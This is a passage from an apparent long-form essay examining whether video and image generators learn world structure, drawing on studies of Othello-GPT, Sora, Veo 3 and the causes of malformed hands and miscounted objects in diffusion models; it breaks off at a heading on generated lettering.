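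A result by Vafa and colleagues limits how far the Othello findings extend. The Othello model trained on championship games does not treat identical boards as the same state, and replacing a small share of its moves with other legal moves makes most of its games invalid. Random games reach many positions that no expert would allow, much as random taxi routes covered streets that efficient routes avoid. Internet video is probably closer to the championship games, since people film what they find worth filming. Othello is also far simpler than a kitchen, with 64 squares, three possible contents for each, and rules without exceptions.

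### Sora as a world simulator

When OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, its report *Video generation models as world simulators* called scaling up video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The report described several abilities that it attributed to scale alone. When the camera moved, people and objects shifted consistently in three dimensions. Objects often, but not always, persisted while hidden or out of frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora could generate the game's world and control a player in it. The report also showed samples that improved as OpenAI used more computing power for training.

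The same report listed failures. Sora did not accurately model glass shattering, and eating did not always change the food as it should. Long clips became incoherent, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Sora's successes are weaker evidence than the Othello experiments. OpenAI judged them by eye, chose which clips to show, and gave neither success rates nor details of the model. Footage from moving cameras and footage of half-eaten burgers are both common, so a model that had learned only surface statistics could produce many of the same clips. OpenAI also reported no experiments that probed or edited Sora's internal representations to show what it used to generate them. Sora's failures don't settle whether it learned world structure either, because a model that represents objects fairly well could still get breaking glass wrong if it had seen too few examples.

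Sutskever has become more cautious about scale. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. If he is right, fixing some errors that seem to come from too little training will require a different method of learning.

### Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained for

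If a video model has learned how the world is arranged, it should be able to use that knowledge for more than making clips that look like its training footage. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. Without any extra training, they gave the company's Veo 3 model a starting image and a written instruction, then judged whether the resulting eight-second video carried out the task. They analysed 18,384 videos from Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2, across 62 tasks with 12 attempts each and seven more tasks that they measured in detail.

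| What Veo 3 had to show | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| The same scene after the camera zooms in and back out | 12 |
| Reflections in a rolling mirrored sphere | 12 |
| An inverted view through a rolling glass sphere | 11 |
| A rock sinking when a hand lets go of it | 10 |
| A bottle cap floating when a hand lets go of it | 7 |
| Objects falling as they would on the Moon | 6 |
| Materials reacting to a Bunsen burner | 3 |
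| A person getting a walnut out of an aquarium with a tool | 11 |
| The same, without anything passing through the glass | 1 |

The optical results are impressive because the correct reflection depends on the layout of the particular room. The walnut result is less impressive. The person got the walnut out in nearly every clip, as would happen in an imitation of similar footage, but the glass remained a solid barrier in only one. In other failures, a falling glass landed without breaking and then rose upright, and two colliding objects paused on contact before an invisible force pushed them together.

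Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. They argue that a poor prompt can hide what a model can do, so measured performance is a lower bound on its ability. When they asked Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern of coloured cells, its success rate on random patterns ranged from 4 to 68 per cent across ten phrasings of the request.

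A rare success is weaker evidence when it could easily happen by luck. A bottle cap can do little except float or sink, so seven successes in twelve is close to what a coin toss would give. A legal path through a maze is much harder to produce by luck. Veo 3 found one in at least one of ten attempts for 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, which was announced about half a year earlier.

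That is a large gain, but success in the best of ten attempts is a much weaker achievement than reliable success. A model with only a 14 per cent chance of solving each maze on any one attempt would get the same score:

$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

If some mazes are easier than others, the true average for a single attempt must be higher than 14 per cent, but it could still be far below 78. In another test, the models had to separate out one to nine animals and line them up. With ten attempts, Veo 3 produced the right number in up to 93 per cent of cases, compared with about 69 per cent for random guessing. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy for a maze that a program can check, but hard when a robot has to predict whether a cup will fall.

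It is also unclear how new the tasks were and which part of the system solved them. Nobody trained Veo 3 specifically to separate objects from their background, but it did this better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video. The service uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a separate language model could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone. This test did not cover the physical scenes, where a language model could easily supply the fact that rocks sink.

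Extra attempts help only when the errors are random. In one set of visual analogies, Veo 2 and Veo 3 were shown an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. Veo 3 did well when the change was in colour or size. On reflections and rotations, both models scored below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and taking the most common answer from ten attempts made the scores worse. Veo 2 tended to copy the object unchanged, while Veo 3 usually reflected or rotated it, but about the wrong axis.

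## The case for partial structure, and what an error can prove

Veo 3 got the mirrored sphere right every time but hardly ever kept the aquarium glass solid. On a third view, such unevenness is normal, because training gives a network many local rules that each work in a narrow range of cases, and some variables that correspond to real features of a scene. These pieces are unevenly connected, and the network doesn't always use the ones it has. If this is right, an error in one kind of scene is weak evidence about other kinds.

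### Many small rules for one Othello board

Melanie Mitchell reached a version of this view through Othello-GPT. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table holds only memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

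In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses this representation to predict moves, but she doubts that it is as compact and adaptable as a person's would be. Her main evidence is a student project that the forum user jylin04 (2024) described in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. The students found neurons that act like very specific rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. This is often right, but it fails if the move at A4 trapped discs in some other direction. Some rules contradict each other, but large numbers of them together almost always give the correct board.

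Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict planetary positions. She thinks such a network would not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

The students studied how the network gets from a list of moves to a board. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT tested the next step, from the board to the legal moves, and the network still predicted legal moves well even for boards that no game can reach. Both findings can be true. The network would then use a patchwork of rules to compute a real variable, and use that variable in a fairly general way. jylin04 also could not rule out that the network had learned a single short algorithm alongside the rules.

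### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network draws the picture one pixel at a time, taking the pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each generation from 15 candidates. The researchers trained the second, which has the same architecture, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

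The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. The trained network builds the two sides separately, and they match only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink. Similar changes in the trained network distort the whole skull.

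Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, each active in different contexts. "Entangled" means that functions that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour in an image generator may also change the leaves in the background. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and the mechanisms don't interfere with each other.

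The skull example proves that two networks with the same output can differ greatly inside. It is weaker evidence about large generators, because a network that learns only one skull gains nothing from a general rule of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on a vast number of skulls might produce such a rule.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models comes from behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb. It failed each time the researchers asked for an ape instead, twice by adding two extra thumbs. The researchers take this as a hint that the generator has separate procedures for human and ape hands.

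The thumb test rules out the explanation that the generator cannot draw an extra thumb, but it doesn't distinguish partial structure from surface statistics. Pictures of people with extra thumbs are probably far more common than pictures of apes with them, so a model that had learned only surface statistics could fail in the same way.

### What would refute the view

GPT-4 no longer makes the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have merged its separate ways of adding, or may still be fractured and only cover more cases. But if failures support the view and successes don't count against it, no result could refute it.

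The objection holds if ordinary output is the only evidence. But *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention. Researchers can therefore test the view by changing a network and seeing how far the change spreads.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this with the V-shaped function $y=|x|$. They built networks by hand in which a single weight could change the slope of both arms, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. They then trained each network on the right arm alone, towards a different slope and back, over many cycles. The hand-built networks kept the left arm much more accurate, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on images. However, a large enough jump in slope broke the hand-built networks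 too.

Researchers could run a similar test on video by training a generator further on clips of balls falling under weak gravity, then asking it for clips of falling cups, plates and keys. If these all fell more slowly while a ball rolling across a level floor kept its usual speed, the model would have something close to a single mechanism for gravity, which would refute the partial view for gravity. The view would also fail, for the opposite reason, if no internal variable affected the output in any kind of scene.

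Fragments can also merge during training. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Training used 60 per cent of the possible pairs, and the network soon answered those correctly but failed on most of the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump researchers call grokking. Freeborn thinks fragmented solutions are more common because they are easier to find and to keep. This merger depended on a penalty for large weights and on a task with one simple, exact rule, and few things in ordinary video follow such a rule.

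### Competence and performance

A network may also represent something correctly but fail to show it in its output. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that the distinction between what a system does and what it knows should apply to machines, as it already does to infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity. When they drop their toys, the reason may only be poor control of their hands. Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm a real lack of knowledge.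 Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, and he still didn't learn its grammar.

For fair comparisons, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. In one experiment, people given the same list chose the same labels as the machines more often than chance.

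In another case, nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but did little better than guessing when asked whether two shapes were the same. People find this easy, and a restricted list of labels cannot explain the difference, because they and the networks chose between the same two answers.

The distinction can easily become an excuse, since a defender can blame any error on some limit of performance. To make the defence convincing, researchers have to identify the limit, remove it and check whether the error disappears.

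### Where an error can enter

Researchers can look for these limits at particular points in a generator. Suppose somebody asks for three cups on a shelf, one of them falling, and gets four cups, one hanging in mid-air.

The training data may contain few falling cups, or few captions that give the number of objects. The text encoder may lose the number, or fail to apply "falling" to only one of the cups. The autoencoder may discard detail such as a thin handle, and the sampler may take steps too large to settle on one clear layout. The training objective may have given small objects too little weight compared with the wall behind them. Or the network may lack knowledge of number or falling, the explanation Marcus prefers.

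Some of these causes are easy to check. Researchers can pass a real photograph through the encoder and decoder, without diffusion, to see what compression alone damages. More sampling steps should reduce errors caused by coarse steps. Starting from an image that already contains the three cups makes the count depend much less on the text encoder. If the cup still hangs in the air after these checks, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation.

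The other causes are harder to separate. Training on more clips of falling cups might fix the error, but that would not prove that the network already had the knowledge. When a network lacks knowledge, the reason is often too little training data.

### Human errors as a check

People make systematic errors about the physical world too. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked college students to predict the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many thought the ball would keep curving, but it would travel straight.

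In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) gave 80 students the same problem with both a ball and a stream of water. 31 students drew the right path for the ball and 53 for the water. Solving the water problem first didn't significantly improve their answers about the ball. In a second experiment, one student explained that water shoots straight out however twisted the hose is, but still expected the ball to follow the curve of the tube. As with the man's thumb and the ape's thumb, the students could apply a principle in one setting and not in another.

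Bicycles give a similar result. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson asked people to add the pedals, chain and missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. Over 40 per cent of the non-experts in her first experiment made at least one serious error, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would interfere with steering. Almost as many chose a wrong picture from a set of four, so poor drawing was not the main cause. Yet nearly all the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride.

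Better tests remove some human errors. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) reports that adults chose the correct path from the tube more often when they saw the ball moving. Other errors persist in practice. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) describes an experiment in which people had to drop a ball on a target while walking. About half released it directly above the target and missed, because the ball kept moving forward as it fell.

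Psychologists also disagree about what causes such errors. According to Vicovaro, some think people hold a fairly coherent but mistaken theory of motion, while others think people's knowledge consists of small, loosely connected pieces. The second position is close to the partial-structure view of neural networks.

The comparison with people is limited in several ways. A cyclist can see and feel a real bicycle, which supplies much of what memory lacks, but a generator working from a text prompt has no such access to a real scene. People also show their knowledge of bicycles by riding them, and drawing one is a side task. A video generator's main task is making the picture, so it may have no separate skill that would reveal hidden knowledge. Similar errors can also have different causes. Mitchell suspects that limits on memory and energy push people towards general models, whereas a large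 network has room for enormous numbers of specific rules.

Human errors therefore show that serious mistakes can coexist with useful knowledge, but they don't show that any particular generator has such knowledge. They also help set a fair standard for judging models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability.

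### How much one error can prove

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how strongly an error supports one hypothesis over another. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a generator has learned only surface statistics in some area, $W$ the hypothesis that it has learned world structure there, and $E$ the error. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid W)}$$

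The last fraction compares how likely the error is under each hypothesis. All the numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

Suppose that 12 per cent of hands would be malformed if $S$ were true, and 10 per cent if $W$ were true, since compression and sampling can spoil a hand even under $W$. One malformed hand then multiplies the odds of $S$ by only 1.2, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. Shifting the odds twentyfold would typically take about 1,400 pictures, even if both rates were known precisely, and they are not.

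In two otherwise identical opening clips, a ball rolls towards a low hump at different speeds. The fast ball should go over the hump and the slow one should roll back, but the generator sends both over. Suppose this result has a probability of 80 per cent under $S$ and 5 per cent under $W$. It then multiplies the odds in favour of $S$ by 16, raising the probability of $S$ from 50 per cent to 94 per cent.

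This strong result depends on whether the difference in speed reaches the network. If compression hid most of that difference, a model with world structure would often fail too. With a failure probability of 60 per cent under $W$, the factor would drop to about 1.3, and the same error would raise a probability of 50 per cent to only 57 per cent.

The rule also shows how vagueness weakens the partial view. Suppose researchers test 20 such pairs with different objects. If a vague version of the view treats every number of failures from 0 to 20 as equally likely, each number has a probability of about 5 per cent. Under $W$, with an independent 5 per cent chance of failure on each pair, the probability of no failures is about 36 per cent. A perfect score would therefore favour $W$ over the vague version by about 7.5 to 1. A better version would predict which pairs fail, for example that the generator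 gets balls right at every speed and bottles wrong at every speed.

Patterns across many outputs are therefore more informative than a single bad picture:

| Pattern | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Most attempts from the same prompt are right, and the wrong ones differ | Chance in sampling, with little evidence of missing knowledge |
| Pull toward the common case | A request for a four-fingered hand produces five fingers | Frequent training examples outweigh the request |
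| Insensitivity to the deciding variable | The ball crosses the hump at either speed | The model does not represent speed or does not use it, provided that the difference survived compression |
| Recovery when told the answer | The slow ball rolls back once the prompt says that it will | The model can draw the outcome but did not work it out from the scene |

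## Why generated hands and bodies go wrong

Hands would be hard to draw even for a network that had learned their anatomy. *Annotated Hands for Generative Models* (Yang, Gandhi and Turk, 2024) suggests several reasons. Training pictures may contain few hands, or show them small. A hand has 15 joints that can each take many angles, and it has no usual upright position, as a face or a car does. The four fingers besides the thumb also look much alike. These difficulties could equally have kept a network from learning that hands have five fingers. Later work looks for the cause of extra fingers in how diffusion models estimate the score.

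### Samples that land between clusters

Suppose that an image were a single number instead of thousands of pixel values, and that every training image had a value near −1 or near +1. If each cluster is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two are equally common, the score (the gradient of the log probability) is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \frac{-x+\tanh(x/\sigma^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, mostly near zero. The score pushes a sample towards −1 just left of the midpoint and towards +1 just right of it. This switch is more abrupt when the clusters are narrower. The score's slope at the midpoint is $(1/\sigma^2-1)/\sigma^2$, which is 12 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 9,900 for $\sigma=0.1$.

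Early in sampling, noise blurs the clusters together and the score changes gradually with $x$. In the last steps, the score changes almost abruptly between the clusters, and a neural network tends to learn a smoother curve instead. At $x=0.05$, the true score for $\sigma=0.1$ is about 95, which soon carries a sample to the cluster at +1. If the network had learned the curve for $\sigma=0.5$ instead, the score would be about 0.6, and sampling could end with the sample still near the middle. The true probability density there is less than a billionth of a billionth of its value at the peaks.

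In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) named this effect mode interpolation. A mode is a peak in the probability density. They trained a small diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3, and drew 100 million samples. Some samples landed in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. These became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap. When the researchers sampled with the true score instead of the learned one, no samples landed in the gaps, so the learned score was the cause in this toy case.

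The next experiment used small black-and-white pictures divided into three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5 per cent of the generated pictures did. Averaging the pixels of two training pictures would give faint shapes, not a second crisp square, so Aithal and colleagues attribute the extra shapes to blending in the network's internal activations. When they plotted activations from the network's narrowest layer, those for pictures with two squares lay between those for pictures with one square near the top of the picture and those for pictures with one near the bottom.

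In a study of mode interpolation, researchers trained a generator on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Of the generated pictures they labelled, 88 showed hands with five fingers and 40 showed hands with missing or extra fingers. The link to mode interpolation here is an analogy between a hand with six to eight fingers and a picture with two squares. If the index finger is in slightly different places in two similar poses, a blend of the poses could keep a finger in both places. But the study did not trace any six-fingered hand to such a pair of poses.

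At each sampling step, the network's output implies an estimate of the finished picture, and this estimate tends to fluctuate more for wrong hands than for right ones. By discarding the samples that fluctuated most, the researchers could remove 80 per cent of the wrong hands and keep 81 per cent of the right ones. They describe this as diffusion models "knowing" when they hallucinate, but that overstates the result, because a sample near a steep part of the score will fluctuate whether or not the network represents fingers.

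Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the smoothing account by adding a training penalty for scores that change too gradually. In a pixel-based generator, the share of malformed hands fell from 23.3 to 5.2 per cent in one comparison and from 11.0 to 5.0 per cent in another. The different starting rates make the size of the effect uncertain. Still, the penalty contains no information about fingers, so at least some of the errors did not come from a lack of anatomical examples.

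The gain was much smaller in a latent diffusion model, where the share of malformed hands fell from 19.7 to 16.5 per cent. In pictures of chessboards, the share of illegal positions also fell, from 71 to 56 per cent in the pixel model and from 11.7 to 9.3 per cent in the latent one. Smoothing is probably one of several causes of these errors.

Score smoothing is also part of what makes generators useful, since a network that fitted the score of its training set perfectly would only produce copies. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studied training points spread along a line and showed that a smoothed score can place new samples in the gaps between them. These samples are good if real data fill the whole line. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also points out that some interpolations produce desirable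 combinations of attributes.

Smoothing between training images can produce a realistic hand in a pose halfway between two photographed ones, but it can also produce a hand with six fingers, which real hands almost never have. Smoothing alone doesn't distinguish between these cases. To produce the first and avoid the second, a network needs something more, such as a representation of the number of fingers.

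### Patches that match only their surroundings

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the errors to how much of the picture each calculation uses. They studied small convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of input pixels (locality) and apply the same calculation across the picture (equivariance). They then worked out the best denoiser possible under those two restrictions. For the pixel at position $u$, its estimate of the clean value is

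$$\hat{x}_0(u) = \sum_{p} w_p(u)\,p_c, \qquad w_p(u) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t[u]-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,p\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Here $p$ runs over every patch of every training image, $p_c$ is the pixel at the centre of the patch, and $x_t[u]$ is the noisy patch around $u$. The weights $w_p(u)$ add up to 1. The formula is the same as for a perfect copier of training images, except that it uses patches instead of whole images. Each part of the picture converges to some training patch, but distant parts can converge to patches from different images, so the result is a mosaic.

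Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A denoiser with access to the whole picture would reproduce only those two. One that uses patches of three by three pixels can produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns, and in each of them every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. In the same way, each finger in a generated hand can look right next to its neighbours while the total is wrong. (Garbled lettering may have a similar local cause.)

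To test the theory, the researchers gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They adjusted the formula for the edges of the picture and matched its patch size to the networks at each stage. For the best-matched network on each of four image collections, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. On small pictures of clothing, the formula also reproduced specific mistakes, such as three-legged trousers and tops with three arms.

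The networks used large neighbourhoods early in sampling, but near the end they used neighbourhoods less than about five pixels across. At that point, one region of the picture can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. For these networks, the error does reflect a lack of information, because the early steps could set the right layout, but the late steps have no access to the total number of legs and so cannot correct it.

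The theory covers small convolutional networks and was not tested on hands. Most current generators also use attention, which is not limited to a neighbourhood. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a pretrained network that had attention layers, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, against 0.48 for the formula that copies whole images. The network often seemed to turn the formula's incoherent mosaic into a recognisable object. Locality therefore explains part of what such a network does, but attention corrects some of the incoherence that locality causes.

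Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, studied larger models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They restricted the attention between image positions so that each position could draw directly only on those nearby. The noise estimates stayed close to the originals except during a limited stage of sampling. They differed most when the prompt had the most effect, which in Stable Diffusion 3 was very near the start.

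This suggests that a strong generator uses the whole picture to settle the overall content early, then fills in much of the detail locally. An extra finger could still appear while it fills in that detail. But Zhang and colleagues checked whether images kept their class and did not check finger counts. Information could also travel beyond one neighbourhood by passing through several layers.

Using a larger patch of the image does not by itself fix these errors. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* extends the patch formula to generators that work on discrete tokens, and there too the theory reduces to matching whole training images when the patch covers the entire image.

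According to that 2026 paper, the novelty comes from the restriction. A network with attention must therefore use distant information for something other than recognising whole training images, such as keeping the number of fingers right.

### Counting errors under controlled conditions

Fu and colleagues measured how often generators produce the wrong number of fingers or objects. They used 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands and built two other sets of 30,000 pictures each. One showed triangles, squares and pentagons, and the other showed computer-rendered mugs, apples and clocks on a table. Every picture in these two sets had at least one object, and no more than one of each kind. They trained a generator on each of the three sets, then used a separate network to count the fingers or objects in its output. Hands too deformed to count went in their own category.

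| Sampling method | Steps | Shapes, wrong count | Objects, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, too deformed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order fast solver | 25 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| First-order fast solver | 100 | 2.3% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Second-order fast solver | 25 | 3.8% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Second-order fast solver | 100 | 2.2% | 7.9% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
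| Original diffusion sampling | 1,000 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

Going from 25 to 100 steps reduced counting errors for shapes and objects but raised them for hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complex pictures, though they did not test this. The increase is partly because fewer hands were too deformed to count, so more could be counted and found wrong. Among countable hands, the first-order solver's error rate rose only from 15.8 to 16.3 per cent.

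The original method, with 1,000 steps, did best on every measure, but about one hand in nine still had the wrong number of fingers. Unlike the fast solvers, it also adds fresh noise at each step, so the gain may not come from the smaller steps alone. Coarse sampling explains some of the errors, and the rest must come mainly from the network's estimates.

Standard measures of image quality can miss these errors. The most common one, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), uses features from an image-recognition network to compare the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. Deformed hands became more common as FID rose, with correlations above 0.88. Counting errors also tended to rise with FID for the tabletop objects, but they tended to fall for the hands, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest FID could end up with more six-fingered hands.

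Fu and colleagues also trained a generator to produce a silhouette of the hand (a mask) along with each picture. At 100 steps with the first-order solver, wrong finger counts fell from 14.6 to 10.5 per cent and deformed hands from 10.6 to 2.3 per cent, but the FID worsened from 25.2 to 34.7.

Yang and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with a generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that learns to detect fakes. They added three image channels that labelled each finger, each finger segment, and whether the hand was left or right. When they trained the network on real photographs, a hand detector's average confidence in the generated hands rose from 0.43 to 0.69. Detector confidence measures anatomy only indirectly. But this type of network doesn't estimate a score, so errors in the score cannot be the whole reason that generated hands go wrong.

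Both results fit the idea that the usual training loss gives too little weight to the structure of a hand, since the networks produced better hands once training rewarded that structure directly. The results don't show that the networks had already learned the structure from pictures alone, because the masks and labels supplied it.

### Error rates in 2026

People and hands remain harder for generators than other subjects. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts based on 651 photographs of people, hands, objects and scenes, and gave each prompt to Midjourney, Imagen or FLUX. In the main study, 29 participants looked for defects in 600 of the generated pictures, and the researchers excluded six participants as unreliable. Only 18 pictures of people and hands looked free of defects to most of the remaining 23 participants, compared with 136 pictures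 of objects and scenes. If the 600 pictures kept the proportions of the full set, that is about 6 per cent of the pictures of people and hands and about 45 per cent of the pictures of objects and scenes.

These figures don't measure the rate of anatomical errors. The prompts deliberately described complicated scenes, with several people or objects touching. An artificial look also counted as a defect, and it was a common complaint about Imagen's pictures. People may notice a flaw in a hand more readily than one in a pile of groceries. Hu and colleagues don't give version numbers for the three generators, so the result may not apply to the newest ones.

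The rate of anatomical errors depends heavily on the model and the prompts. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, wrote 500 prompts that called for gestures, contact between body parts and full-body poses. Human raters found anatomical errors in 97.5 per cent of pictures from SDXL, a 2023 model, and 45.2 per cent of those from FLUX.1-dev, released in 2024. On a separate set of 1,250 prompts about dance, film and similar subjects, an automated judge found errors in 22.3 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's pictures. Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, list five collections in which 65 to 71 per cent of the pictures contain visible faults, but most of those pictures come from older generators.

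Three studies from 2026 cover more recent models, but none gives the share of hands that the newest generators get wrong. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (August 2026) recorded nine miscounts and 12 geometry faults for Gemini 3 Pro Image, and eight miscounts and 16 geometry faults for FLUX.2, across objects of every kind. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a collection of pictures with obvious faults, reports that Midjourney's faults were most often in hands and limbs. Because the collection includes only faulty pictures, it cannot show how common these faults are. *ImagenWorld* (2026) also lists distorted human figures among recurring errors.

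### What preference training can fix

Li and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by training on pairs of pictures. They started with generated pictures of people that human annotators had approved, then damaged one part of each, for example by redrawing a hand with an extra finger. The annotators checked about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept 10,652. The two pictures in each pair were nearly identical outside the damaged area, so they differed mainly in anatomy.

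Their method adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one example over another. Let $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ be the denoising loss of the model in training and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ that of the original model, with errors in the damaged region counted 11 times as heavily as those elsewhere. The quantity to adjust is

$$\delta = \big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x_{\text{bad}})-\mathcal{L}_\theta(x_{\text{good}})\big]-\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{bad}})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{good}})\big]$$

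$\delta$ is positive when the trained model fits the good picture better, relative to the bad one, than the original model did. Training moves $\delta$ towards a small target (0.01 for FLUX.1-dev) instead of making it as large as possible, because very large values harmed overall picture quality.

Human-rated errors fell from 45.2 to 26.8 per cent for FLUX.1-dev and from 97.5 to 85.7 per cent for SDXL. Comparisons on FLUX.1-dev, scored by the automated judge, help to show what made the difference:

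| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Pictures with anatomical errors |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 41.7% |
| Good pictures only | 39.1% |
| Pairs of separately generated pictures, ranked by a reward model | 41.5% |
| Good pictures paired with damaged copies, standard preference training | 29.3% |
| The same pairs, with the region weighting and target | 28.9% |

More examples of good anatomy helped only a little, while direct contrasts between good and bad anatomy helped a lot. The training was also brief, at 3,000 steps of 16 pairs, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. This favours the view that FLUX.1-dev already had much of the ability needed to draw plausible bodies but applied it unreliably. The SDXL result also fits this view. Li and colleagues found that the method needs a base model whose anatomy is already minimally plausible, so it seems to strengthen existing abilities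 better than it creates new ones.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. FLUX drew the approved pictures itself, but an added network supplied a skeleton taken from a photograph. The skeleton gave FLUX the arrangement of the body, which is the knowledge in question. The pairs also added information about which hands people consider wrong. A model could use that information to avoid the look of an extra finger, such as a crowded row of knuckles, without representing how many fingers a hand has.

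When a prompt asked for a particular number, such as a person counting to five on their fingers, the retrained models still sometimes drew a realistic hand showing the wrong number. Li and colleagues attribute this to the base model's difficulty in following prompts, which is possible, since a correct hand can hold up any number of fingers. But better anatomy does not guarantee that a prompt can control how many fingers are raised.

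A more telling experiment would be to train an image generator only on pairs of human hands, then prompt it for a cartoon character with four fingers and for ape hands, to which a generator had failed to add a single extra thumb on request. If the ape hands improved and the cartoon hand still had four fingers, the training would probably have strengthened a general representation of how hands are built. If the ape hands were as bad as before and the cartoon hand had five fingers, the training would only have made the usual human hand more likely.

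## Why generated lettering goes wrong

A misspelt sign is easier to diagnose than a malformed hand. The prompt gives the exact wording, and a program can check the result against it. Researchers can also separately test the text encoder, the autoencoder and the denoising network, all of which contribute to the errors.

### Encoders that receive words without their letters

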